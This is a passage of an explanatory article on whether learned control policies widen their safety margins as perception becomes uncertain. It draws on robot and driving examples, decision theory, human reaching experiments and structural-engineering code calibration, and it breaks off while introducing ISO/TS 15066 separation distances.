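# Do learned policies keep appropriate safety margins when their perception is uncertain?

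## What a safety margin is and how to tell whether a policy has learned one

A safety margin is the room that a person or system leaves between an action and a harmful outcome because they cannot be sure of the facts. It can be a distance, a time, a cut in speed or an extra check. For example, a driver or driving software estimates the distance to the car ahead and keeps a gap long enough to brake in. Fog makes that estimate less reliable, so a gap that was right in clear air is probably too short, and the driver or software should widen the gap, slow down or hand over control.

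A policy is a rule that turns what a system senses into what it does. A learned policy is usually a neural network whose numerical weights come from training. The question is whether learned policies become more careful, and by the right amount, as their sensing and understanding of the world become less reliable.

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has been investigating a real version of the fog case since October 2024. Its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal, of Tesla cars using Full Self-Driving, a driver assistance system that relies on cameras alone. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired its cameras' view, or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in which the system lost track of the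 vehicle ahead or never detected it.

### How a policy learns and what it cannot see

In reinforcement learning, the system acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its weights to increase the total reward it can expect. A car might receive a small reward for each metre of progress and a large penalty for a collision. Nobody tells it what gap to keep, so it learns one that led to high reward in training.

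Behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, uses an expert's demonstrations to train a network that maps situations to the expert's actions. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) treats this as a regression problem. Behaviour cloning uses no reward, so any safety margin has to come from the demonstrator. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains that small mistakes can also grow, because a cloned policy that strays from the expert's path reaches situations the expert rarely or never met, becomes less accurate there, and strays further.

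Fog adds partial observability, which means that the policy cannot see everything that matters to its choice. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the textbook answer. The policy should act on a belief state, the probability of each possible state of the world given the whole history so far:

b_t = p(w_t | h_t)

Here w_t is the state of the world at time t, and h_t is the record of past observations and actions. Bayes' rule updates the belief with each new observation. A policy that acted on this belief could lengthen the gap whenever the lead car's position became more uncertain. Computing the belief and the best policy exactly is usually intractable, so real networks use a memory or a few recent frames instead. Some get only the latest reading, and a single number such as "40 metres" doesn't show how good the measurement was.

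### Sensing error, model error and ignorance

Sensing error is the difference between what a system perceives and what is there. For example, a camera might put the car ahead at 40 metres when it is at 34. The typical size of this error is its standard deviation over many readings, written σ (sigma). Model error is a mistake in what the system has learned about how the world behaves, and it is largest where the system has little experience. A car trained on dry roads may measure the gap perfectly and still greatly underestimate its stopping distance on ice.

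A second, independent distinction is between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) describes aleatoric uncertainty as the part that no further information can reduce, because the outcome itself is partly random. Epistemic uncertainty comes from ignorance, and learning more can reduce it. The distinction looks useful for a policy because leaving more room is the only remedy for aleatoric uncertainty, whereas checking may be a more efficient response to epistemic uncertainty.

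But whether uncertainty can be reduced depends on what the agent can do. Hüllermeier and Waegeman warn that the distinction between aleatoric (irreducible) and epistemic (reducible) uncertainty is not absolute, and that a change of context can turn one into the other. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, give the example of a chatbot. Given only what a user has typed so far, its uncertainty about the right answer is irreducible, but one follow-up question may remove it. They cite the engineers Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, who concluded that the two labels mainly express which uncertainties a modeller intends to reduce. A car in fog can likewise wait for another frame or slow down to gain time to look.

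As a result, people now use the terms loosely. The agent in *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (2026) classes doubt about what the user wants as aleatoric, then resolves it by asking. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) disputes the other half of the definition, because some ignorance can't be reduced by any amount of data from the place where the system works, only by data from somewhere else. For example, a car can't learn about black ice by driving more miles in a desert. The most practical advice for safety margins is probably that of *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024), which derives measures of uncertainty from the decision at hand and its losses. For a safety margin, this means considering how wrong the system might be, how large the loss from a mistake would be, and whether taking another look would incur less loss than keeping more distance.

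### The margin-response test

Seeing one car drive carefully in fog is weak evidence that it adjusts its margin for uncertainty, because it might drive that way in sunshine too. A proper test changes the perception error while holding the task fixed, measures the margin before and after, and compares the change in margin, called the margin response, with the best change. The best margin, or appropriate margin, depends on the size of the error, how bad failure is, and how much is lost by being careful. Decision theory gives a formula for it. *The role of feedback for sensorimotor decisions under risk* (2026) gives an example from soccer. A penalty aimed close to the post is harder to save, but a player whose shots scatter widely does better to aim further inside.

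In *Compensation for Changing Motor Uncertainty*, Hudson, Tassinari and Landy (2010) ran a test of this kind on nine people. Participants reached quickly for a green circle one centimetre across, which overlapped a red circle. They earned money for touching green and lost money for touching red. In one session, the experimenters made the on-screen image drift left or right at random halfway through the reach. The hand follows such drift by reflex, and the drift came too late for anyone to correct for it. For eight of the nine participants, the sideways variance of the landing points rose to between 2.5 and 3.8 times its normal level.

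Those eight aimed further from the red circle. Their shifts closely followed those of an ideal planner that tracks only the overall size of its errors, with a slope of 0.94, where 1 would be a perfect match. But the errors had grown only sideways, so the best plan was to shift more when the red circle lay to the side than when it lay above or below. Participants shifted about equally in every direction, which left them too little margin to the side and too much above and below. The drift did not disturb the ninth person's reaches, and that person's aim points did not change, which suggests that the others were responding to their own errors and not simply to seeing the picture move.

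People are an imperfect benchmark, though. In *Sub-optimality in motor planning is retained throughout 9 days practice*, ten of fifteen participants still planned their movements suboptimally after nine days. In earlier experiments that the paper reviews, people were too willing to take risks when a higher gain came with a chance of no gain or a loss.

Holding the task fixed is hard because a driver's distance from the car ahead also affects how well the driver can see it. *Why do drivers maintain short headways in fog?* (Saffarian, Happee and de Winter, 2012) starts from the observation that human drivers often follow more closely in fog than in clear weather. In one set of motorway measurements that it cites, about 30 percent of vehicles were within two seconds of the car ahead when visibility was 150 metres, about 2.5 times the clear-weather share. Some of this is surely a reduced safety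 margin, but drivers who follow closely also see the lead car's outline more sharply and react to it faster. In the paper's own simulator study of 27 drivers, people felt more at risk and steered more actively once the lead car was out of sight. In *Car following decisions under three visibility conditions and two speeds* (Broughton, Switzer and Scott, 2007), drivers split into two groups at the higher speed. One group stayed within sight of the lead car at headways shorter than official advice, and the other dropped back beyond visible range.

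A tester therefore has to record speed as well as distance, because distance alone can mislead. Drivers in *Foggy perception slows us down* (2012) averaged 67.9 km/h in clear simulated conditions and 53.1 km/h in fog. They were trying to hold set speeds, so they probably slowed down more because they misjudged their speed than because they decided to be careful, but slowing down still shortened their braking distance.

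Extra checking also counts as a safety margin. *Risk-Aware Decision Policies for Agents Under Noisy Perception* (2026) compares three fixed rules for an agent that must judge whether something is food or a predator. Suppose the agent puts the chance of food at 60 percent and has a confidence threshold of 80 percent. The same sensing error then leads to three different behaviours. The "blind" rule picks the more likely label and approaches. The "skeptical" rule stays away because neither label passes the threshold. Only the "verify" rule gathers more information, using energy to get a better observation before deciding.

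None of this works unless the policy receives some sign that the error has changed. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a July letter to Tesla, NHTSA asks about detection and response separately: which poor-visibility conditions the system recognises while staying engaged, which make it hand control to the driver, whether it brakes or slows at that point, and which conditions it cannot recognise at all. When a car drives on as before in fog, the fault is in its policy if it detected the fog, but otherwise it needs a better detector.

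### Possible results

Suppose a car with perfect sensing needs a gap of 25 metres at a given speed, the best gap grows with σ as in the first row below, and training covered σ from 1 to 4 metres. The figures are invented to illustrate the patterns a tester might meet.

| | σ = 1 m | σ = 4 m | σ = 8 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best gap | 30 m | 45 m | 65 m |
| No margin | 25 m | 25 m | 25 m |
| Fixed margin | 45 m | 45 m | 45 m |
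| Margin grows too little | 30 m | 36 m | 44 m |
| Margin grows too much | 30 m | 60 m | 100 m |
| Right only within the training range | 30 m | 45 m | 45 m |

At σ = 4 metres, the fixed margin happens to be correct, so a policy that uses it would pass a test run only at that value. The policy in the last row would pass even a test at two values of σ if both were inside the training range. Overreaction is also a failure, since a car that drops back 100 metres holds up traffic for little extra safety.

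Human grip comes close to the pattern in the first row. In 2015 experiments described by Neuroscience News, Alkis Hadjiosif and Maurice Smith of Harvard found that people squeeze an object harder than its expected weight requires, and that this surplus grows in proportion to the load's variability. Grip force was three times as sensitive to the standard deviation of the load as to its expected value. Earlier researchers had assumed that the surplus was a fixed fraction of the force needed, like a safety factor in engineering. A surplus proportional to variability keeps the chance of a slip about the same when the load becomes less predictable, whereas a fixed fraction lets that chance rise.

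### Why success rates cannot settle the question

Most studies of learned policies under noise report how often the policy still succeeds. That measures robustness, but a policy can be robust without increasing its safety margin.

Hao (2026), in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, trained a simulated robot arm to reach a goal past two pillars that the policy could not observe. The pillars stood in nearly the same places every time, so the policy could learn their usual positions, but it could not detect their width. Without a penalty for coming close, the arm learned to pass within 9.6 millimetres of a pillar, and its success rate fell below 10 percent when Hao increased the pillars' radius from 30 to 55 millimetres. A second policy, trained with an added penalty for coming within 80 millimetres, kept a clearance of 47.9 millimetres and succeeded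 more than 88 percent of the time across the same range of radii.

The second policy has a high success rate with wider pillars, but it does not adjust its margin for them. It keeps the buffer it learned at the training radius, and each extra millimetre of pillar radius reduces that buffer by a millimetre. About 23 millimetres remain at the largest radius, and a wide enough pillar would leave none. The buffer also makes the path about 19 percent longer, whether the pillars are wide or narrow. A fixed buffer may be the best available choice for an arm that cannot see what it is avoiding, and Hao presents it that way, but it is not evidence that the policy adapts.

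Success rates can also hold up because the policy reduces its perception error. Averaging ten independent distance readings cuts σ by a factor of about three, so a car that does this needs less extra room. Nor does a falling success rate prove that the policy was careless. A policy with a perfect margin response may well crash more often in fog than in sunshine, because the best margin accepts some added risk when the only way to avoid it is to stop driving.

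### Two meanings of calibration

Civil engineers and machine learning researchers mean different things by "calibration". In civil engineering, code calibration sets safety margins directly. It means choosing the factors in a design code by which engineers multiply loads or divide strengths, so that structures built to the code reach a target reliability.

Calibration is how well the confidence a system reports in itself matches how often it succeeds. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, measures it by grouping an agent's runs by predicted chance of success and comparing each group's average prediction with the share of its runs that succeeded. Of the runs rated at 70 percent, 70 percent should succeed.

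An agent can pass that test and still be reckless. The blind rule in the food and predator example approaches at 51 percent, and a more accurate estimate would not make approaching any wiser. An agent also needs a rule for how to act on its estimate. Matsnev's agents, which are built on large language models, report a separate score for how incomplete the user's request is, as when someone asks for a shirt without giving a size or colour. Once the score reaches a set threshold, the agent must ask before it acts. Moving that threshold changes how often the agent asks, even if its confidence scores are no more or less accurate.

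## How large a margin should be for a given sensing error

Take a small robot that cleans a tabletop and has to stop before the edge. It measures its distance from the edge with an error that follows a normal distribution (the bell curve), with mean zero and standard deviation σ. If it plans to stop m centimetres short, it falls whenever an error in the dangerous direction exceeds m. The chance of that is Φ(−m/σ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable comes out below z. Each centimetre of margin leaves a strip of table dirty, at a cost of c, and a fall costs L. The expected cost of one stop is then

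C(m) = c·m + L·Φ(−m/σ)

At the best margin, one more centimetre costs exactly as much as it saves in expected falls. Setting the derivative to zero gives c = (L/σ)·φ(m/σ), where φ(z) = e^(−z²/2)/√(2π) is the height of the bell curve at z. Solving for m gives

m = σ√(2 ln(L/(cσ√(2π))))

The table uses c = 1 and L = 1000, so a fall is as bad as leaving a thousand centimetres of table dirty. Its last column shows a simpler rule, which keeps the chance of a fall at 0.027 percent whatever the sensing error.

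| σ | Best margin | Best margin ÷ σ | Chance of a fall | Expected cost | Margin for a fixed 0.027% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cm | 3.5 cm | 3.46 | 0.027% | 3.7 | 3.5 cm |
| 2 cm | 6.5 cm | 3.25 | 0.057% | 7.1 | 6.9 cm |
| 4 cm | 12.1 cm | 3.03 | 0.12% | 13.3 | 13.8 cm |

The best margin grows with the sensing error σ, but slightly less than proportionally. With a worse sensor, the robot must add more centimetres of margin to get the same reduction in risk, so it should accept a little more risk. Even using the best margin in both cases, it falls more than four times as often at σ = 4 cm as at σ = 1 cm.

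Under the simpler rule, the margin is exactly proportional to σ, as it is in human grip. The fixed multiple, here 3.46, corresponds to the target reliability index in an engineering design code. The rule is practical because users only need to choose an acceptable probability of a fall, without assigning a penalty to one. In this example, it performs only slightly worse than the best margin, with an average loss of 14.1 per stop at σ = 4 cm, against 13.3.

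The best margin depends only weakly on the penalty for a fall, L, because L appears inside a logarithm and a square root. At σ = 1 cm, making L ten times as large raises the best margin from 3.5 to 4.1 cm, whereas making the sensor four times as noisy raises it to 12.1 cm. This weak dependence on L relies on the thin tails of the normal distribution. A real sensor that occasionally fails outright produces large errors far more often, so a margin of three or four σ gives less protection than the table suggests.

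### When no margin is worth its cost

The formula has a solution only if L is larger than cσ√(2π), which with these numbers means σ below about 399 cm. As σ increases, the best margin rises to a maximum of 242 cm, when σ is also 242 cm, and then shrinks to zero at 399 cm. Beyond that, the loss from an extra centimetre of margin outweighs the reduction in risk. If the robot has to aim to stop on the table, its best choice is then to drive to its estimate of the edge, even though it will fall half the time.

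No tabletop has room for a margin that large, and a sensible robot would have declined the task long before that point. Suppose declining carries a penalty of 50. The best margin then grows normally until σ reaches about 17.5 cm, where the margin is 44 cm. Above that σ, the robot should not start. So as a sensor gets worse, the right response can change from keeping more distance to stopping or handing over.

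### When the robot cannot tell how good its sensor is

So far the robot has known σ. Now suppose that its lens is clean half the time and dirty half the time, with σ = 1 cm or σ = 4 cm, and that nothing in its input shows which. It has to choose one margin for both cases, so it minimises

C(m) = m + 500·Φ(−m) + 500·Φ(−m/4)

The best overall margin is about 11.2 cm, with a mean cost near 12.5. This is close to the best margin for the dirty lens and far from the midpoint between the best margins for the two lens conditions. A robot that planned for the average σ of 2.5 cm would keep a margin of 8.0 cm, with a mean cost of 19.6.

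A margin that is too small raises the expected loss far more than one that is too large. Keeping the clean-lens margin of 3.5 cm with a dirty lens causes a fall on about one stop in five, which raises the expected loss from 13.3 to 197. Keeping the dirty-lens margin with a clean lens raises it only from 3.7 to 12.1.

A robot that can detect whether its lens is clean or dirty keeps a margin of 3.5 or 12.1 cm accordingly, with a mean loss of 8.5 per stop. That is about 3.9 lower than the loss without this signal, so a signal of sensor quality is worth at most 3.9 per stop. The robot without the signal keeps 11.2 cm in both conditions and would therefore fail a test of whether its margin responds to sensing error. More training would not help, because no policy with the same inputs could do better. The robot needs a dirt sensor or a memory of how much its recent readings have varied.

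### Paying for a better look

The robot could also reduce its sensing error. Averaging four independent readings halves σ, which cuts the expected cost from 13.3 to 7.1 when the lens is dirty (σ = 4 cm), but by only 1.8 when it is clean (σ = 1 cm). If the time and battery used by the three extra readings add 3 to the expected cost, the robot should take them only when the lens is dirty. Averaging helps less if the readings share an error, for example because the dirt shifts them all the same way.

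David Szczecina's *Risk-Aware Decision Policies for Agents Under Noisy Perception* shows this trade-off over many decisions in a simulation of 50 agents foraging among 150 pieces of food and 20 predators for up to 750 time steps. Szczecina varied the chance that an agent sees food labeled as a predator, or the reverse, from 0 to 50 percent. At error rates up to 10 percent, agents following the blind, skeptical and verify rules all survived about 700 steps on average. Blind agents, which act on the likelier label, still lasted about 650 steps at 20 percent but only 200 at 50 percent. Verify agents, which spend energy on a second look when their confidence is below 65 percent, survived longest at every error rate.

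As the noise rose, the skeptical agents stopped to look more often and more of them starved, but they still ate more on average than the others because they lived longer. In a harsher version, where agents mistook predators for food one and a half times as often, the skeptical rule did about as badly as the blind rule at the highest noise level. Making labels more accurate evidently helps more than refusing to act on doubtful ones.

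The verify rule is fixed, but it makes the agent look more often when perception is noisier, because the agent is less confident. However, Szczecina wrote all three rules by hand and the agents do not learn. The simulation therefore shows that checking helps, but not whether agents would learn to check through training. The 65 percent threshold also isn't based on how bad being eaten is compared with missing a meal. If being eaten were as bad as losing 19 meals, an agent should approach only when it is at least 95 percent sure of food.

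### When caution is not optimal

The tabletop robot needs a margin because a fall is far worse than stopping short. Without that asymmetry, the noise level can have no effect on where the robot should aim. Suppose the robot has to stop on a painted line, and its penalty is the square of the distance by which it misses in either direction. If it aims a distance a from the line, its expected penalty is a² + σ². The choice of a doesn't affect σ², so the robot should aim at the line however noisy its sensor is.

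In some control problems, the best controller treats its best estimate of the state as if it were exact, a property called certainty equivalence. It holds throughout linear-quadratic control, where the next state is a linear function of the current state and action, plus noise, and the cost is quadratic in the state and action. When the sensors are also noisy and all the noise is normally distributed, the problem is called linear quadratic Gaussian (LQG) control. In its solution, a Kalman filter combines past readings and actions into an estimate x̂ of the state, giving less weight to readings from a noisier sensor. A regulator then sets the action u = F·x̂, where F depends on the costs and on how the system moves but not on the noise. The controller therefore reacts less to each reading when the sensor is noisier, which an observer might mistake for caution, but it adds no safety margin.

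Certainty equivalence is also the name of a way of learning to control an unknown system, in which a designer fits a model to data and then treats it as the truth. Mania, Tu and Recht (2019), in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, proved that the resulting loss in performance grows with the square of the model error when that error is small. The proven bound for an earlier method, which deliberately allowed for model error, grew in direct proportion to the error. Ignoring a small enough error is therefore the better choice. But the proof requires a very accurate model. At larger errors, ignoring the error might make the system unstable, while the cautious method still has a guarantee.

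LQG control turned out to be weak on stability. A stability margin, unlike a safety margin, measures how far the real system can depart from the model before the feedback loop becomes unstable. Regulators that measure the whole state exactly have a guaranteed stability margin. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that there is no guaranteed margin once a Kalman filter has to estimate the state.

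Doyle's proof is an example with two state variables in which the stability margin can be made arbitrarily small. *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement learning* (2018) gives a numerical version. The loop stays stable only if the strength of the control action is between 0.9802 and 1.0007 times what the model assumes, so a motor that is 0.1 percent too strong would make it unstable. In Doyle's example, designing the controller for larger random disturbances also makes the margin smaller.

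The problem still arises in practice. *Robust Bilinear-Noise-Optimal Control for Gravitational-Wave Detectors* (2026) designs controllers for the alignment system of LIGO, the US gravitational-wave observatory. Every pure LQG controller that beat the hand-tuned one on both performance measures had a poor stability margin. The paper proposes adding an explicit bound on robustness to the optimisation.

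Learning a controller from data does not avoid the difficulty. In *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers*, Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues (2026) derived a lower limit on the performance gap between the best controller and a linear controller learned from a fixed set of recorded runs. The limit applies to any learning algorithm, including those that give a policy a stack of past observations to compensate for missing information. It is high when the best controller is sensitive to quantities that are hard to estimate from the recordings, as in some classic fragile systems, including a variant of Doyle's. Choosing better experiments or redesigning the system can lower the limit.

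To make a linear-quadratic controller respond to the amount of noise, a designer has to change what it optimises. Tsiamis, Kalogerias and colleagues (2020), in *Risk-Constrained Linear-Quadratic Regulators*, give the example of a flying robot that tries to hold its position on a line. At each step a gust of size β, greater than 2, pushes it with probability 1/β, and otherwise the air is still. The average push is always 1, so the standard controller leans 1 unit into the wind whether the gusts are small and frequent or huge and rare. The authors add a limit on how unpredictable the cost may be, and the best action becomes

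u = −x − 1 − (μ/(1 + 2μ))·(β − 2)

where x is the robot's position and μ ≥ 0 is larger when the limit is stricter. For gusts of 10 units, the robot leans 1 unit at μ = 0, 3 units at μ = 0.5 and almost 5 when μ is very large. It is now off its mark on most calm steps, which is the price of being closer to it when a gust comes.

The lean appears only because gusts come from one side. With symmetric noise, the risk-limited controller keeps the same aim and corrects deviations more firmly in directions where the noise and the penalty are both large. *Linear Quadratic Control with Risk Constraints* (Tsiamis, Kalogerias and colleagues, 2021) extends the result to noisy sensors. In that case, the strength of the correction depends on the spread of the controller's prediction errors, so sensing error affects the action again. Some reinforcement learning methods make a similar change by giving bad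 outcomes extra weight in training.

### How well people choose their margins

Psychologists have tested people on both kinds of problem, the edge and the painted line. In *Risky visuomotor choices during rapid reaching in childhood* (Dekker and Nardini, 2015), 15 adults and 48 children had under a second to touch a target circle that overlapped a penalty circle. The experimenters varied the distance between the circles and set the penalty at one point or five. They used the scatter of each person's touches to calculate where that person should have aimed. A line fitted to the adults' actual aim points against their best ones had a slope of 0.97 and an intercept of 0.01 cm, almost a perfect match on average. Individuals varied a good deal around that line, and the best aim point explained about half of the variation. The slope also mixes differences in payoff with differences in precision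 between people, so it is less direct evidence that people adjust their margins to their error than the experiment in which Hudson and colleagues made people's reaches more variable.

Children aged 6 to 11 aimed too close to the penalty area. The youngest earned as little as 40 percent of their best possible score, while adults averaged more than 90 percent. Yet the children judged their own accuracy about as well as adults did when asked how often they would hit circles of various sizes. They knew how unreliable they were but chose aim points that left too little room for error.

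High scores are also weak evidence that adults know their own errors. Zhang, Daw and Maloney (2013), in *Testing Whether Humans Have an Accurate Model of Their Own Motor Uncertainty*, simulated a planner with a badly wrong model of its errors. It assumes that touches land evenly across a disc, when they really cluster in the middle. In a reaching task like Dekker and Nardini's, this planner would still earn 97 percent of the maximum score. The tabletop robot's cost also changes little near its minimum. At σ = 4 cm, keeping a margin of 11.2 cm instead of 12.1 cm raises the cost by only about 3 percent.

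Zhang and colleagues asked 18 trained people which of two shapes would be easier to hit. Ten chose roughly as if they knew how widely their touches scattered. The other eight in effect picked the shape with the larger area, as if the variance of their touches were more than four times its real value. Nearly everyone ignored that their touches scattered more vertically than horizontally.

People do worse when the reward is highest right next to the danger. In *Motor planning under temporal uncertainty is suboptimal*, Ota, Shinya and Kudo (2015) had participants press a button about 2.3 seconds after a signal. In one version, points fell off equally on both sides of the target time. As with the painted line, the best plan was to aim at the target regardless of scatter, and people did so to within a millisecond on average. In another version, points rose up to the target time and dropped to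 zero just after it. Given their scatter, the 16 participants should have aimed about 270 milliseconds early, but they aimed only about 154 milliseconds early, and 15 of the 16 left too small a margin. They lost about 8 percent of the score they could have had, though they were playing for points and not for money.

Practice did not correct this. In *Sub-optimality in motor planning is retained throughout 9 days practice*, 15 people made 2,250 attempts at the version with the sudden drop and saw their score after each one. Their timing became steadier over the first four days, but those who began too bold or too cautious mostly stayed that way. One person kept a fixed margin before the deadline, however variable their timing was.

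*The role of feedback for sensorimotor decisions under risk*, the newest of these experiments, measured the margin response directly and found it much too small. 120 people looked quickly at a bar, half of which earned points and half of which lost them, with the largest gains and losses next to the boundary. In the second half of the session, the experimenters added random errors to the gaze positions they reported back. People moved their gaze away from the boundary by 0.09 degrees on average, about a third of the shift that the extra noise required. They may have attributed the errors to the equipment, since the instructions had said that a different algorithm was now calculating where they looked. People who saw their score after every look performed best. Those who saw summaries of their last 30 scores did worse, although a summary shows the spread more directly. Even in the best group,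 59 percent of looks under noisy feedback landed too close to the penalty.

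## How engineering codes set safety factors

People often leave too small a safety margin, even after days of practice. Engineering codes set the margin rather than leaving it to each designer. A structural design code lists a few partial factors, one for each kind of load and strength. The designer uses them to increase the loads and reduce the strength, and accepts the structure if the reduced strength still covers the increased loads. Committees choose the factors in advance, through a process called code calibration. The same steps can be used to set a learned policy's margin after training.

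Numerical safety factors are fairly recent. *Safe Design* (Hansson, 2006) dates the earliest recorded use of the term to an 1858 manual by W. J. M. Rankine, and reports that the German railway engineer A. Wöhler recommended a factor of 2 for tension in the 1860s. A part with a factor of 2 should carry twice the largest load engineers expect on it. That factor stays the same however well they know the load, whereas calibration sets each factor according to the uncertainty in the quantity it applies to.

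### From a failure condition to a partial factor

Köhler (2020), in *Calibration*, works through a beam 6 metres long that carries a permanent load along its length and a variable load at its middle. The first step is to write down the limit state, the boundary between standing and failing. If R is the bending that the beam can resist, and G and Q are the bending that the permanent and variable loads cause, the beam fails when

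R − G − Q < 0

Köhler then models each of the three quantities with a normal distribution, using the means and standard deviations below, in kilonewton-metres. The remaining columns are calculated from these values.

| | Mean | Standard deviation | Sensitivity factor | Design value | Characteristic value | Partial factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength (R) | 60.1 | 6.0 | 0.70 | 42.5 | 50.2 | 1.18 |
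| Permanent load (G) | 9.0 | 1.35 | 0.16 | 9.9 | 9.0 | 1.10 |
| Variable load (Q), yearly maximum | 15.0 | 6.0 | 0.70 | 32.6 | 24.9 | 1.31 |

On average the beam has 36.1 units of strength to spare. The standard deviation of that surplus is √(6.0² + 1.35² + 6.0²), or 8.6. Dividing one by the other gives the reliability index:

β = 36.1 / 8.6 = 4.2

The average beam is therefore 4.2 standard deviations away from failure. For normal distributions, the chance of failure is Φ(−β), which here is about 1 in 75,000 per year. This is the same calculation as the tabletop robot's chance of falling, with surplus strength in place of distance from the edge.

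The sensitivity factor α measures how much each quantity contributes to the overall uncertainty. It equals the quantity's standard deviation, as it acts on the beam, divided by 8.6. The permanent load is so predictable that it contributes little. To get the design values, Köhler shifts each quantity by α × β standard deviations in the dangerous direction. The strength drops to 42.5, and the loads rise to 9.9 and 32.6, which add up to 42.5. This is the most likely combination of values at which the beam would fail.

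Designers normally start from characteristic values rather than means. These are conventional percentiles: the strength that only 5 percent of specimens fall below, the average permanent load, and a high percentile of the largest variable load in a year. For the variable load, Köhler uses the 95th percentile, while the Eurocodes, the European family of structural codes, typically use the 98th. The partial factor is the ratio between the characteristic value and the design value, taken in whichever order makes it greater than 1.

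The factors can only be judged as a set. Factors of 1.05 for strength, 1.34 for the permanent load and 1.44 for the variable load give exactly the same beam as those in the table, so a strength factor of 1.05 does not by itself make a code lax.

The sensitivity factors depend on the finished design, so a designer would have to solve the whole reliability problem to find them, and would then no longer need partial factors. The Eurocodes avoid this by fixing α at 0.8 for the main strength and 0.7 for the main load. The squares of the true sensitivity factors add up to 1, while the squares of these fixed values add up to 1.13, so the fixed values are slightly cautious in most cases. With a target β of 3.8, they can give a β of up to 4.04. But they give a β below the target if nearly all the uncertainty comes from either strength or load, which Köhler puts at a true α above about 0.96 for strength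 or 0.9 for load.

### A strength factor worked out

With these fixed values, a strength factor depends only on the target β and on the material's coefficient of variation V, which is its standard deviation divided by its mean. For a normal distribution and a characteristic value at the 5th percentile,

γ = (1 − 1.645·V) / (1 − α·β·V)

With a reliability index β = 3.8, a sensitivity factor α = 0.8 and a coefficient of variation V = 0.10, a material's characteristic strength is 0.836 of its mean strength and its design strength is 0.696 of the mean. The safety factor is the ratio of the two, 1.20. For a material twice as variable (V = 0.20), the characteristic and design strengths fall to 0.671 and 0.392 of the mean, and the safety factor rises to 1.71.

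| V | Characteristic strength ÷ mean | Design strength ÷ mean | Factor (normal) | Factor (lognormal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.918 | 0.848 | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| 0.10 | 0.836 | 0.696 | 1.20 | 1.15 |
| 0.20 | 0.671 | 0.392 | 1.71 | 1.32 |
| 0.30 | 0.507 | 0.088 | 5.76 | 1.51 |

The design strength is always 0.8 × 3.8 = 3.04 standard deviations below the mean. This is the fixed-multiple rule from the tabletop example, where the robot kept 3.46σ from the edge. The safety factor grows faster than in proportion to V because its denominator, the design strength, approaches zero as V rises. Above V = 0.33, the design strength would be negative.

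Engineers usually model material strength with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the strength is normal, because strength cannot be negative. The last column shows the resulting factors. At V = 0.05, which *Optimal, reliability-based code calibration* (Sørensen, 2002) gives as typical of steel, the choice of distribution barely matters. At V = 0.20, the upper end of Sørensen's range for structural timber, switching from a normal to a lognormal distribution lowers the factor from 1.71 to 1.32.

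### Fitting one set of factors to many structures

Factors that suit a 6-metre beam don't suit every beam. In Köhler's example a short beam mostly carries the unpredictable variable load, and a long one mostly carries the predictable permanent load. Recalibrating for each length would defeat the purpose of a code, so the code writers look for the single set that comes closest to the target over a whole range of designs. They minimise

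Σ w_j (β_j − β_target)²

where β_j is the reliability index of design j and w_j reflects how common that design is. Sørensen's full procedure has seven steps. Code writers define the range of structures, set the target, decide how many factors to allow, model the typical failures, choose a measure of closeness such as the one above, solve for the factors, and verify the result. Some measures count a shortfall more heavily than an excess, which makes sense for the same reason that the tabletop robot should err towards the larger margin.

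Köhler compares his three factors with an older format that has one overall safety factor, which adds as much reserve for a load that engineers know well as for one they can hardly predict. When both formats are fitted to the same range of beams, the sum of squared deviations from the target is 0.026 with three factors and 1.88 with one. With his loads and the fitted overall factor of 2.20, β is about 3.3 for a 4-metre beam and 4.3 for a 20-metre beam, so the short beam is about 70 times as likely to fail. The three fitted factors give 4.1 and 4.2 for the same beams.

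### How the target depends on the consequences

Sørensen also shows how to derive a target from costs, using the same condition that set the robot's best margin. The target therefore depends on both the damage from a failure and the price of preventing it. The values Sørensen gives are one-year reliability indices recommended by the Joint Committee on Structural Safety.

| Consequences of failure | Safety is expensive | Normal cost | Safety is cheap |
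|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 3.1 | 3.7 | 4.2 |
| Moderate | 3.3 | 4.2 | 4.4 |
| Large | 3.7 | 4.4 | 4.7 |

The top left corner allows roughly one failure in a thousand per year, and the bottom right about one in a million. Existing codes are simpler. The Eurocodes leave out the cost of safety and recommend a minimum β over 50 years of 3.8 for ordinary structures and 4.3 for those whose failure would be most serious. *Calibrating Partial Factors* (Nadolski, Rózsás and Sýkora, 2019) reports that the US standard ASCE 7-10 sets yearly targets from 3.7, where few people are at risk, to 4.4, where tens of thousands are.

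Stricter safety targets require little extra material. With V = 0.10 and a normal distribution, raising β from 3.8 to 4.3 cuts the calculated chance of failure by a factor of more than eight but raises the strength factor only from 1.20 to 1.27. The increase is small because the normal distribution has a thin tail, which is also why the tabletop robot's margin changed similarly little with the penalty for a fall.

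These targets are hard to compare across codes. The Eurocode target of 3.8 over 50 years corresponds to about 4.7 over one year, while the international standard ISO 2394 sets a one-year target of 4.2 for moderate consequences, which allows about ten times as many failures. Part of the gap may come from different probability models, since the same design has a different β under each. *Structural reliability codes for probabilistic design* reports that two probabilistic codes can be about equally justifiable yet imply monetary costs of failure that differ by several orders of magnitude.

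### The distance between a robot and a person

Structural codes mostly multiply and divide. Machines that share space with people or with each other need an added distance, as Hansson notes of the minimum separation between aircraft. For industrial robots the rule appeared in ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification on robots that work alongside people. It covers a mode called speed and separation monitoring, in which the robot slows or stops before a person can reach it. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring*, give the formula for the protective distance:

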